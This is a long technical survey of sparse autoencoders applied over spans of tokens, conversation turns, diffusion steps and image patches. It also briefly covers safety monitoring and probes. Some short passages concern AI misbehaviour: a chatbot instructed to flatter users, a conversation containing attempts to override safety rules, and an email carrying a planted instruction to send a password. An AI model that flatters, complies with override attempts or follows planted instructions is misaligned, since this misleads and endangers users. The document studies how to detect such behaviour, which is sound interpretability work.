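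Suppose such a filter covers three positions and appears once in the signal, with coefficient 3. Its dot products with the signal at five successive starting points are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, but the correct code is 0, 0, 3, 0 and 0. An SAE encoder with a threshold of 1.5 would keep the values 2, 3 and 2, and the middle of the reconstruction would be more than twice as large as it should be.

Convolutional methods usually avoid this by computing the code in several steps. *Convolutional Matching Pursuit and Dictionary Training* (Szlam, Kavukcuoglu and LeCun, 2010) uses a greedy method that repeatedly takes the best match and subtracts it from the signal. In the example, it would take the 3 and leave nothing to match. Grosse and colleagues instead solve the L1 problem exactly for a short stretch of the signal at a time. After two passes, their solutions were within a tiny fraction of a percent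 of the optimum.

Some ambiguities remain no matter how the code is computed. Suppose the dictionary has filters for $c$ that span two positions and three positions. The code can then represent a run of five as two followed by three or as three followed by two, with the same error and the same penalty. Which code a given run receives would depend on noise.

*Working Locally Thinking Globally* (2016) gives conditions for recovering the right code that depend on the dictionary's coherence $\mu$. This is the greatest similarity between any two dictionary elements, counting shifted copies of a filter as different elements. A standard theorem guarantees recovery if the code has fewer than $(1 + 1/\mu)/2$ nonzero values. For a large set of filters with 128 samples each, $\mu$ is at least about 1/16, so the theorem covers at most eight nonzero values in the entire signal, however long it is. The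 paper's guarantee instead applies a similar limit to each neighborhood of the signal.

These figures are for signals with one number per position. With thousands of numbers per position, as in activations, different filters can be much less similar to each other, but a filter with a constant direction resembles its shifted copies in any number of dimensions. For the three-position filter, $\mu$ is at least 2/3, and the limit falls to one copy per neighborhood. Recovery can succeed beyond the limit but isn't guaranteed.

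In *Convolutional Dictionary Learning*, Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg (2017) say that learning the filters is harder than encoding with known ones, and they found very large differences in performance between the available algorithms.

### Almost no tests on network activations

Despite this long history, there is almost no evidence about convolutional dictionaries for network activations. No published study seems to have trained filters that slide along the tokens of a text and compared them with an ordinary SAE. It is unknown whether one filter would replace several latents in a real language model, or how often overlapping copies of a filter would make the code ambiguous.

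*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains SAEs that learn linear maps for how a network's activations change when its input is transformed, for example by a rotation, so the same latents can represent all the transformed versions. A convolutional dictionary similarly reuses its latents across shifts, where the map is just a move to another position.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries that they call "convolutional", but the windows cover neighboring layers instead of neighboring tokens. Each latent belongs to one window and does not slide, so the windows share no weights. The loss improved about linearly as the window grew from one layer to all of them, and no window length gave an especially good improvement for the compute it required.

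### Temporal crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE whose latents read from several activations at once and reconstruct all of them. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it for the activations of one token at different layers. A temporal crosscoder uses a window of $n$ neighboring positions in place of the layers:

$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{n} W_{\text{enc}}^{k}\,x_{t+k} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+k} = W_{\text{dec}}^{k}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}^{k}.$$

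The whole window has one code $f$, and each offset $k$ has its own encoder and decoder weights. A latent can therefore have directions $A$, $B$ and $C$ at three successive offsets, like the filter in the table.

A convolutional code produces a single reconstruction of each activation by summing filters that start at different positions. A crosscoder instead reconstructs each window separately, using only that window's code, and ties each pattern to particular offsets in the window. A four-token phrase can fit entirely within a five-token window at two offsets and be cut off at six others, and the architecture does not make these eight cases share a latent.

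Bristow and Lucey describe the same problem for signals cut into blocks, where arbitrary alignment inflates the number of patterns the dictionary needs. Sliding the window one token at a time does not remove it, since each window still needs a complete reconstruction of its own. (They also write that patch-based coding becomes equivalent to convolution once the data include every patch. That is hard to square with the shifted copies in patch dictionaries, which come from reconstructing each patch separately.)

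Alignment matters much less for a feature that outlasts the window. "French" looks the same at every offset, so one latent with the same direction at every position in the window can represent it in every window inside a French passage. The latent also combines evidence from several tokens. Suppose the signal for "French" averages one standard deviation above the threshold, with independent noise at each token. A position-wise latent is off at 16% of the tokens. A latent that sums the signal over five tokens, with five times the threshold, is off in 1.3% of the windows. The improvement is smaller if the noise also lasts for several tokens.

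The sparsity penalty affects whether weak, lasting features benefit from a crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues multiply each latent's value by the sum of the lengths of its decoder directions. Under this penalty, a crosscoder latent covering all 36 positions of the weak feature would have the same threshold as 36 separate activations, so representing the feature would still not reduce the loss. They also discuss using the square root of the summed squared lengths, which would make the penalty six times smaller, enough for the latent to reduce the loss. With TopK, the latent counts as one of the window's active latents however many positions it covers.

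### TempBench and backtracking

*Crosscoding Through Time* introduces temporal crosscoders for language models and TempBench, a benchmark for dictionaries meant to capture structure over time. Temporal crosscoders beat ordinary SAEs and other temporal designs in both synthetic settings and in two of the four real-world ones. No other design won as many real-world tasks, but this does not show that temporal crosscoders can generally replace the others, especially since the same paper introduced both the method and the benchmark.

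The largest gain was in backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Temporal crosscoders detected it at a 40% higher rate than ordinary SAEs and were 15% more effective at inducing it. If these gains are relative, their absolute size depends on the baseline. A 40% improvement could raise the detection rate from 50% to 70%, or from 10% to 14%.

A window could plausibly help detect backtracking, because a phrase like "wait, that can't be right" is clearer as a whole than at any one of its tokens. The window could use the order of the tokens or merely add up weak evidence from each. Adding up evidence may be enough, since SAEs trained on averaged passages in *Beyond Token Scale* detected 66% of backtracking passages without the usual cue words. Comparing a temporal crosscoder with an SAE trained on the average of the same window would show how much the separate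 weights for each offset contribute.

### Multi-token transcoders

Attention can connect tokens at any distance, including tokens too far apart to fit in a fixed-length window. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic develop multi-token transcoders, which use the language model's own attention to move latents between positions. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs its input, a transcoder predicts a later activation. Multi-token transcoders read the activations entering a layer and predict either the output of the layer's attention or the activations leaving the layer.

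An ordinary encoder first computes each latent's value $f_j(s)$ at every source token $s$. The layer has several attention heads, and head $h$ gives token $s$ the weight $A_h(t,s)$ when it computes its output at token $t$. Each latent combines these patterns in its own way:

$$m_j(t) = w_{j0}\,f_j(t) + \sum_h w_{jh} \sum_{s \le t} A_h(t,s)\,f_j(s).$$

A decoder then turns the moved values $m_j(t)$ into the prediction at $t$. The first term leaves a latent where it is, so the transcoder can also represent computations that don't move information.

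Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 latents on an 18-layer transformer and found many with clear attention patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as the 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracks sentiment that is about to reverse, contributing positively up to the reversal and negatively after it. Many latents add their value at the current token and subtract it at the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues are unsure what these latents are for but suggest they may work like edge detectors. In a convolutional dictionary, a two-position filter with weights of opposite sign would take the same difference.

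They also trained a version in which each latent could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error, and its latents more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. This suggests that a single movement of information is often spread over several heads, so a latent tied to one head or one fixed offset would capture only part of it.

Unlike Temporal Feature Analysis, a multi-token transcoder reuses the model's existing attention patterns, so a researcher can see which heads carried a latent and from which token. It does not explain why those heads attended to that token. For example, when a model answers a multiple-choice question by attending to one of the options, the important step is choosing the option, and the transcoder takes that choice as given.

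### Denoising steps as a sequence

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX start from random noise and apply the same network many times, removing some of the noise at each step. Each location in the image therefore has a series of activations, one per step. Coarse structure usually appears in earlier steps than fine detail.

This sequence suits separate weights for each offset better than text does. Every image goes through the same steps in the same order, so step 3 is always at the same position in the window. Layers also have a fixed order, which is perhaps why crosscoders first worked well on them. There is also little reason to let a latent shift between steps, because the network computes different things in early and late steps.

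In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) encode a whole series of activations at once. Each series contains the activations for one of 64 places in the image, taken from the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six of its 50 steps. They trained a dictionary of 3,840 latents on 3.2 million series from 50,000 generated images, with an average of 50 latents active per series.

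A plain SAE on these series wastes capacity on whatever carries over from one step to the next. Yeung and colleagues therefore fit a linear predictor for each step and replace every activation after the first with the part that its predecessor does not explain:

$$r_i = x_i - (W_i\,x_{i-1} + b_i).$$

The SAE then encodes $(x_0, r_1, \dots, r_5)$. If something enters at the third step with strength 2 and persists unchanged, the raw series is $(0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2)$. If the predictor predicts this persistence perfectly, the new series is $(0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0)$, which a latent confined to one step can represent. Adding the predictions back to the decoded values recovers the full series.

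Unlike in Temporal Feature Analysis, the predictors are fixed before the SAE trains, so they can't compete with it, and each predictor uses only the previous step. The transformation is also invertible, so Yeung and colleagues can show that it is equivalent to changing how the SAE measures error. Their method penalizes errors in what changes between steps, whereas training on the raw series penalizes errors in what is present at each step.

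They compared the method with an SAE on the raw series, separate SAEs for each step's residuals, and one ordinary dictionary applied to every step. To test whether a code records when something happens, they switched the prompt during generation, from "cat" to "tiger" for instance, at one of four steps. A linear classifier then had to identify the step from the change in the code, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly:

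| | Residualized series | Raw series | Separate SAE per step | One dictionary for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, activations | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained, residuals | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Switch located, all latents | 45% | 31% | 63% | 35% |
| Switch located, best five latents | 40% | 33% | 42% | 32% |

As expected, the residualized SAE reconstructs changes better and activations worse. Separate SAEs locate the switch best, but this is partly a result of their design, since each of their latents belongs to one step. They also give no way to follow a latent from step to step.

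An earlier switch changes the image more, so the timing of the switch could be inferred from the size of the change. After Yeung and colleagues rescaled all changes to the same size, accuracy rose to 54% for the residualized SAE and fell to 27% for the raw one. Accuracy was 60% with the activations themselves, so the residualized code retained most of the information about timing.

The latents also became more specific to one step. In the residualized SAE, 64% of latents had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between steps, compared with 4% for the raw series. But this measure favors the residualized SAE because it uses the same predictors as the training. Measured by plain differences between steps, the shares were 59% and 37%.

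### One dictionary for every step

Another approach encodes each step separately but uses the same dictionary for all steps. The risk is that a latent's meaning may change during denoising, which *TA-SAE* calls temporal feature absorption. The paper distinguishes this from temporal feature splitting, in which a concept passes from one latent to another. Splitting resembles the case of the rotating object that activates a series of latents in turn. Despite its name, temporal feature absorption is different from the absorption of commas into a "comma" latent.

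To address both problems, the paper uses a single dictionary in which every latent has a learned persistence coefficient. Training encourages latents with high persistence to change little between neighboring steps and lets the others respond to brief computations. This is more selective than the contrastive loss of Temporal SAEs, where the researcher decides in advance how many latents should be steady. On activations from FLUX.1-dev, the method reduced both problems while preserving SAE quality on the usual measures.

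*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) instead conditions the encoder on the denoising step. Its dictionary of 10,240 latents covers all 50 steps and four blocks of layers in SDXL 1.0. For each step, the encoder adds a learned number to each latent's input before TopK selects the 20 largest. A latent for coarse layout could thus activate more easily at early steps. The same activation can receive different codes at different steps, so a latent may be on because of the step rather than the image.

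SharedSAE left 40.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49.2% for four separate SAEs, and has 28.1 million parameters to their 104.9 million. A single encoder and decoder of this width need 26.2 million parameters, so SharedSAE uses fewer than 2 million for everything specific to a step or block. The reconstruction scores are harder to compare than the sizes, because Lei and Yao ran the four published SAEs with images generated in a single step, as in their training, and the two methods therefore reconstructed different activations.

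Lei and Yao also used their dictionary to remove content by suppressing the relevant latents. On prompts that tend to produce nudity, a detector found exposed body parts in 59 of 142 original images and in one after suppression. *DifFRACT* (2026) similarly conditions transcoders for FLUX.1, but uses the step to rescale and shift the encoder's input.

Neither kind of conditioning gives the encoder information about activations at other steps. Yeung and colleagues tested this difference on an image-generating transformer by comparing their method with a step-conditioned dictionary of equal size. Using five latents, their method located a change of subject in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for the conditioned dictionary and 33% expected from guessing. When they removed the size of the change, the advantage disappeared with five latents but remained with all latents.

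### What a longer window costs

For Gemma 2 2B, a position-wise SAE with 16,384 latents has about 75 million weights. A temporal crosscoder with the same number of latents has 377 million for a window of five tokens and 3.8 billion for a window of 50. A Persistent SAE adds only one parameter per latent. A convolutional decoder has as many weights per latent as a crosscoder's decoder, so it would be smaller only if sharing filters between alignments let it use fewer latents.

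Residualized SAEs can need far more parameters for their predictors than for the SAE itself. The SAE on Stable Diffusion has about 59 million weights, but Yeung and colleagues fitted a separate predictor for each of five transitions at each of 64 positions, for a total of 524 million weights. These predictors explain 67% of the variance at later steps. Assuming that nothing changes between steps explains 57% with no parameters, so much smaller predictors might keep a good part of the benefit.

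Training takes longer too. Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder across the layers of a language model reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but at large budgets it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. The difference in computation could be larger for windows over tokens, because different tokens probably have less in common than one token at different layers.

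A long window also fits fewer features. A feature that is active for 50 consecutive tokens overlaps a five-token window at 54 positions and fills it at 46 of them. It overlaps a 40-token window at 89 positions but fills it at only 11. At the other 78, either the latent describes tokens where the feature is absent or other latents have to describe part of the run. The window therefore has to be short compared with the features it should capture, although a short window provides less evidence about weak features.

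If the window extends past the current token, the encoder also can't compute that token's code until the later tokens in the window arrive. This doesn't matter for analyzing finished documents, but a safety monitor with a 50-token window could raise an alarm up to 49 tokens late. A window that ends at the current token avoids the delay, but the encoder then has to recognize a feature from its first few tokens, while most of the window still covers earlier text.

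## Averaging activations over passages and turns

An SAE that encodes averages stays the same size however long the span is, unlike a temporal crosscoder, because the average of 500 activations has as many coordinates as one activation. An ordinary SAE can therefore encode a whole chatbot reply as a single code. The code loses the order of the tokens, except for any information about order that the activations already contain.

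### What an average keeps

The table gives the strength of three made-up properties at four tokens:

| Property | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternating property | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Change of plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

Averaging preserves the subject's full strength, cancels the alternating property, and reduces the change of plan to a quarter of its strength. Reversing the tokens would not change the three averages. A weak property present at every token could also produce the average of 0.5.

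Averaging also hides which properties occurred together. If features add and all four texts are the same length, a French contract followed by an English recipe has the same average as a French recipe followed by an English contract.

Averaging over longer spans removes more of the word-level content. Suppose every activation contains the subject at strength 1 and the current word at strength 3, and the directions for the subject and each word are all perpendicular. The subject accounts for 10% of the squared length of a single activation. In the average of 100 activations, each from a different word, each word has strength 0.03 and the subject accounts for 92%. But a word that fills ten of the 100 positions has strength 0.3, so common words and repeated formatting partly remain in the average.

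Averaging activations over many tokens is a low-pass filter, meaning that it keeps slow changes and removes fast ones. A 100-token average multiplies a wave that repeats every 1,000 tokens by 0.98, and one that repeats every 15 tokens by at most 0.05. *Language Through a Prism* (Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman, 2020) filtered the activations of BERT, an early language model, into frequency bands. Classifiers identified a document's topic considerably better from the slowest band than from the unfiltered activations. They identified parts of speech better from the fastest band than from any other band, but better still from the unfiltered activations. *Spectral Probing* (2022) learned a filter for each task during training. Tasks about whole texts relied on low frequencies, while tasks about single tokens used a broad range that always included some low ones.

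### Turn-averaged SAEs

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* applies this idea to conversations. The researchers averaged the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over each turn (one message from the user or the chatbot) and trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and $K = 128$ on the averages. This SAE had about 1.6 million averages to train on, compared with 266 million tokens for a position-wise SAE on the same data.

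They also tried two designs that keep the token-level detail. The decoupled design writes each activation as $x_t = \bar{x} + (x_t - \bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the turn's average, and trains a separate SAE on each part. The nested design is a single SAE that has to reconstruct individual activations with all its latents and the average with only the first $h$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lVert x_t - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(x_t)) \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert \bar{x} - \text{dec}_h(\text{enc}(\bar{x})_{1:h}) \rVert^2 .$$

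Like the high-level part of a Temporal SAE, the first $h$ latents are meant for lasting content, but nothing requires them to have similar values at adjacent tokens. The table gives the squared error divided by the squared length of the target:

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Position-wise | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested, half the latents for averages | 0.116 | 0.167 |
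| Decoupled, $K = 64$ for each part | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The two columns have different targets, so 0.097 and 0.162 are not comparable. Within each column, the specialized SAE does best and the nested one comes close. On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE does worse than an output of zero, which would have an error of 1.

The figure of 0.355 shows that an average is an unusual input for a position-wise SAE, but the position-wise codes may still contain the information. Encoding each token and then averaging the reconstructions gives a squared error no greater than the average squared error over the tokens. But this reconstruction may use thousands of latents over a long turn, while the turn-averaged code uses about 128.

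The decoupled design also makes causes harder to trace, because adding the same vector to every token of a turn changes the turn's mean $\bar{x}$ but not the differences $x_t - \bar{x}$. An intervention on a turn-level latent therefore has no effect on the token-level SAE at the same layer.

### Describing a turn

To compare the dictionaries, the researchers listed the most active latents for each of 2,000 chatbot turns. For single-token SAEs, they ranked latents by their summed or maximum activation over the turn. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized each turn under 24 headings, such as topic, tone and certainty, and then judged which of two lists described the turn more completely.

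The turn-averaged list won 88% of its comparisons on average. Two of its four opponents came from the nested SAE, whose lists did badly, so its 80% win rate against the position-wise latents ranked by maximum is more useful. In another test, the judge used a list to pick the right turn from ten candidates. The position-wise latents did best, with 95% when ranked by maximum and 87% when ranked by sum, compared with 74% for the turn-averaged latents. Averaging removes rare names and odd phrases, which identify a text very well.

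The first result depends on the judge's setup. When the researchers wrote the opening of the judge's answer for it, a common way to control the format, Sonnet's preference for turn-averaged latents fell from 83% to 49%. They concluded that Sonnet is unreliable in that mode. With the smaller model Haiku 4.5, the same change raised the preference from 63% to 83%. A measure that uses no judge, based on the similarity between descriptions and summaries, also ranked turn-averaged latents first. They scored only slightly higher than the nested SAE (0.663 to 0.658), which the judge had ranked near the bottom.

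The way the latents were described may bias the comparison toward averaging. Claude described each turn-averaged latent from whole turns, and each position-wise latent from texts with the most active tokens marked. A latent that responds to incorrect arithmetic could therefore be described as "confidently stating incorrect facts" from whole turns, but as "digits in calculations" from marked tokens. Describing the position-wise latents from whole turns as well would test this.

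Position-wise dictionaries contain some latents for general behavior. The researchers told the chatbot to flatter the user while answering questions, and then told it to be honest. Among the latents that responded more to flattery, the position-wise SAE had one for encouraging and validating phrases, and the turn-averaged SAE had several for praise. The researchers did not measure which SAE did better on this task.

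Turn-averaged SAEs also produced sensible results on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times the length of a typical training turn. For a financial document, the top latents included one for macroeconomics that had no counterpart in the position-wise list. For a text that opens with a paper on drawing grass in computer graphics, the top latents included ones for graphics and video games, but also for deep learning and AI research. The researchers count all of these as aspects of the text. They don't report checking for latents that shouldn't have been active, and they picked the two documents from about 50.

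### Attribution graphs with one node per turn

An attribution graph estimates how latents at one layer affect latents at later layers and the network's output. Position-wise graphs have a node for each active latent at each token, so they quickly become unreadable. Over four layers, the graph for a conversation with ten turns and 250 tokens would have about 128,000 nodes, compared with about 5,000 if it had one node per latent per turn.

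For turn-averaged latents, the weight of the edge from latent $A$ to latent $B$ is

$$W_{A \to B} = a_A \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} d_A \cdot g_t ,$$

where $a_A$ is the activation of $A$, $d_A$ is its direction, and $n$ is the number of tokens in its turn. The gradient $g_t$ tells how much a small change at token $t$ would change the average input to $B$.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tests these graphs in several ways. One test paired a 12-paragraph system prompt (a chatbot's standing instructions) with eight questions, each relevant to one paragraph. That paragraph always received a larger share of the attribution than it did with a neutral question. The increases were small, such as from 6.2% to 7.0% for the paragraph on showing one's work when the question was a multiplication problem. Graphs built from position-wise latents showed similar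 increases, so the test supports the graphs but doesn't show an advantage from averaging.

Another test traced a 14-turn conversation in which the chatbot first refused requests, then complied, and finally repeated itself. Automatic pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300, and the researchers then selected a chain by hand. It led from AI safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons in earlier turns, through a latent for attempts to override safety rules, to one for repetitive text. The position-wise graph had no latent for override attempts and went through "JSON" and chemical names instead. But the researchers' position-wise SAE at another layer did have latents for override attempts, so position-wise training can produce such latents.

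To check the edges, the researchers added a unit vector in the source latent's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target latent's input. They did this for the 40 strongest edges in each of 300 conversations. The change had the same sign as the edge almost every time. Its size also correlated with the edge weight, though less strongly for turn-averaged latents than for the other two kinds.

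Part of this weaker correlation could come from the test itself. For a small change, the expected effect of the intervention is $\sum_t d_A \cdot g_t$, which is $n/a_A$ times the edge weight. Because turn length $n$ and latent activation $a_A$ vary, the effect and the edge weight would not be proportional even if the estimates were perfect. Scaling each intervention by $a_A/n$ would have been a cleaner test.

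Turn-averaged latents also accounted for the smallest share of the network's computation on two standard measures, and nested latents accounted for the largest. The nested design therefore seems the better choice for attribution.

### Reconstructing a chunk or predicting its neighbor

*Turn-Averaged SAEs* changes only the input. *Beyond Token Scale* also changes what the SAE has to produce. The researchers cut documents from the Pile into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and ran Qwen3.5-9B-Base on each chunk separately, so that no chunk's activations contained information from another. They trained three kinds of SAE on the chunk averages, each with 65,536 latents and $K = 128$:

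- Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average it receives.
- Cross-Chunk receives one chunk's average and predicts that of a neighboring chunk.
- Joint-Chunk reconstructs its own chunk with all its latents and predicts the neighbor with the first half of them.

Encoding details that the neighboring chunk doesn't share does little to reduce Cross-Chunk's loss. If a property of the averages has a correlation of $\rho$ between neighboring chunks, a linear prediction from it can explain at most a fraction $\rho^2$ of the neighbor's variance in that property. For a subject with $\rho = 0.9$ this is 81%, and for a particular word with $\rho = 0.1$ it is 1%. With Mean-Chunk, encoding either property would explain its full variance. As with the contrastive loss, however, formatting and style can persist from chunk to chunk, just as meaning does.

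Neighboring chunks have a lot in common. An ordinary network with no sparsity limit explained 68% of the variance in the neighboring chunk's average activation, and Joint-Chunk explained 67%, so the sparse code lost almost none of the predictable variance.

The researchers sampled 1,000 latents from each dictionary and showed a language model ten texts that strongly activated each one. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a concept and no rule about wording or formatting was enough to explain them. By this test, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk latents were high-level, compared with 17.2% for a position-wise BatchTopK SAE and 16.8% for Temporal SAEs. The contrastive loss in Temporal SAEs therefore did not have the same effect as averaging. About two thirds of Mean-Chunk's latents still failed the test, which would be expected if common words and formatting survive averaging.

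The retrieval task was to find a chunk from the same document as the query among 749 candidates. The query and the correct chunk shared at most a tenth of their combined vocabulary. The correct chunk was among the top five 77.0% of the time with Cross-Chunk and 64.1% with Temporal SAEs, the best position-wise method, compared with 0.7% for guessing. The task is very similar to Cross-Chunk's training task, so some advantage was likely.

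To test reasoning, the researchers had a language model write passages that each showed one of five kinds, including backtracking. They chose one latent per kind, then had the passages rewritten without the usual cue words, such as "wait". Mean-Chunk had the 66% detection rate for backtracking mentioned earlier, while BatchTopK and Temporal SAEs stayed under 5%.

The rewriting was harder on the position-wise methods than on Mean-Chunk. The instructions were to remove the words that most activated the position-wise latents, and to add such words to other passages that contained no reasoning. *Beyond Token Scale* acknowledges that this is a stress test designed around the baselines. The test gives good evidence that those latents depended on particular words, but a matching test would also remove the words that matter most to Mean-Chunk.

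The combined score for all five kinds of reasoning is less impressive. It averages the detection rate without cue words and the rejection rate when only the cue words are present, so a detector that never responds scores 50%. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal SAEs 25.9%. Three versions of Joint-Chunk that gave more weight to predicting the neighbor scored between 59.2% and 64.0%.

### Averaging before or after the threshold

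These comparisons change two things together. A chunk-level SAE averages the activations and then applies its threshold, while the researchers apply a position-wise SAE's threshold at every token and then average the codes. The order can matter a great deal. Suppose a latent's threshold is 1 for single tokens and 0.6 for averages, and a passage has ten tokens:

| Input to the latent | Threshold, then average | Average, then threshold |
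|---|---|---|
| 0.8 at every token | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 at one token, 0 at the others | 0.5 | 0 |

Averaging before the encoder's threshold picks up weak, steady features that the threshold would remove at each token, but it can miss strong, brief ones that averaging afterward would keep. Some of the apparent benefit of chunk-level training could therefore come from how the dictionaries are scored, and a position-wise dictionary might do better if researchers averaged before applying its threshold. This is easy to do without retraining. Because the encoder is linear up to the threshold, a latent's input on the averaged activation equals the average of its inputs over the tokens.

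Whether averaging comes before or after the threshold seems to make little difference by itself when grouping documents by subject. In a test on 2,048 scientific papers from eight fields, the share of a paper's nearest neighbors that came from its own field was 66.6% for Mean-Chunk, which averages before the threshold, and 66.7% for BatchTopK, which averages after it. The share rose to 70.6% for Cross-Chunk, which also averages before the threshold. The improvement on this task appears to come from predicting the neighboring chunk.

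The evidence on backtracking is less complete. A passage's score was the highest value at any token for position-wise SAEs, and at any chunk for chunk-level ones. Position-wise latents therefore have far more chances of a false alarm in a passage of several hundred tokens, and the researchers set each cutoff to allow false alarms on at most 5% of ordinary documents. In a follow-up, they averaged the position-wise codes within 128-token chunks and reset the cutoffs. BatchTopK's detection rate on the original passages fell by 31 percentage points, while Temporal's results changed by less than five. So taking the maximum over tokens does not fully explain the gap. But the follow-up still applied the threshold before averaging, and it kept the latents chosen under the old scoring. Ranking and choosing position-wise latents by their averaged inputs would separate the effect of the order of averaging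 and thresholding from the effect of training, but nobody seems to have tried it.

### One code per reasoning step

Language models often solve problems in written steps, which are natural units to encode. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) averages the activations of GPT-2 Medium over reasoning prompts and trains a small SAE on them, with 256 latents and 13 active at a time. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead takes one activation per step, at the delimiter between that step and the next. This works only if the activation at the delimiter contains information about the step.

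Their results suggest that it does, at least for some behaviors. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on a small reasoning model and combined several latents into a direction for reflection, in which the model re-examines earlier steps. On a set of competition problems, strengthening this direction raised the number of reflection steps from 90.5 to 166.9, and weakening it lowered the number to 58.6. They derived the direction from mathematics problems, but it had similar effects on science and logic questions.

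In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a small language model to encode each reasoning step, rather than averaging activations or using an existing one. The encoder takes the problem, the previous steps and the current step as input, and its last activation passes through a sparse layer to produce a code. A second language model reconstructs the current step from this code and the earlier text. Because the decoder also receives the earlier text, the code needs to contain only what is new in the current step, and can leave out, for example, a number copied from a previous step.

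The code is less sparse than most. It has as many latents as the encoder's activation has coordinates, and between 16% and 29% of them are active for a typical step. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on these codes and on position-wise SAE codes that a transformer had combined over each step:

| | Majority or average guess | Position-wise, combined | Step-level, Qwen | Step-level, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
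| Step correct, GSM8K | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Step correct, MATH-500 | 70.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Error in step length, GSM8K | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The step-level codes predict step length almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that a model represents the length before writing the step, because the encoder processes the finished step and the decoder needs the code to reproduce it. Yang and colleagues also infer from the correctness results that language models partly know whether a step is right while generating it. But the classifier receives the finished step through a network trained for the purpose, so its predictions may be based on the step itself. On MATH-500, the position-wise codes did slightly better than the step-level codes.

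To test whether the code leaves out old information, they decoded it after the text of a different problem. Language models rated the result almost completely independent of the original context, with scores from 4.91 to 4.99 out of 5. But the models were told to give nonsense a high score too, as long as it didn't repeat the old context, so a code that contained nothing useful would also pass.

### Locating features within a span

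Averaging over a long text can hide a brief but important event. Suppose a 2,000-token email contains a 20-token instruction to send someone a password, and a latent's input is 10 at those tokens and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 0.1, which a threshold will probably remove. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports this problem in probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones. Using the highest token score instead of an average improved them, because harmless text could no longer dilute the signal.

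The same holds for detecting false statements. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), taking each feature's maximum over the tokens beat taking its average in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though the mean improvement was about two percentage points or less. However, a single noisy token can raise the maximum. As a compromise, one of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest.

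An average over a turn also can't show where in the turn a feature begins. Averaging over a shorter span that slides along the text helps, but a 100-token average still takes 100 tokens to fully reflect a new feature. Shorter averages reflect it sooner but retain more word-level content. In the earlier example, the words account for 8% of the squared length of a 100-token average and 47% for a ten-token average. A nested SAE is another option, because it can also encode each token separately.

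Finding the tokens that activated a latent is easier. The latent's input on an averaged activation is the average of its inputs on the individual tokens, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much each token contributed. These contributions show where the latent's direction was present in the activations, but attention may have copied the information there from much earlier text. Finding the source of that information requires changing activations at individual tokens, whereas the interventions on turn-level graphs changed every token in a turn at once.

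## Images and video

Researchers usually train vision SAEs like language SAEs, one position at a time. They can then map each latent's activations over the image, which makes gaps and flicker easy to see. A latent's activation at a patch may reflect information that attention moved there from elsewhere, a problem that also arises with averaged text activations.

### Patches and activation maps

Researchers who apply SAEs to vision transformers most often study CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which is trained on images alone. Typical versions cut a 224 × 224-pixel image into a grid of 14 × 14 or 16 × 16 patches. They also add a class token, an extra position that collects information about the whole image.

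Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on the activations at all positions in a late layer of CLIP. To show where a latent is active, they multiply each image patch by the latent's activation there, giving a soft outline of the concept. One latent was active on the hen in two pictures with different styles, while latents for "yellow" and "net" were each active in only one of the pictures.

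Lim and colleagues score a latent for a whole image by counting the patches where its activation exceeds a small threshold. This favors concepts that cover large areas. For example, a latent weakly active on 100 patches of sky outranks one strongly active on the four patches showing a bird.

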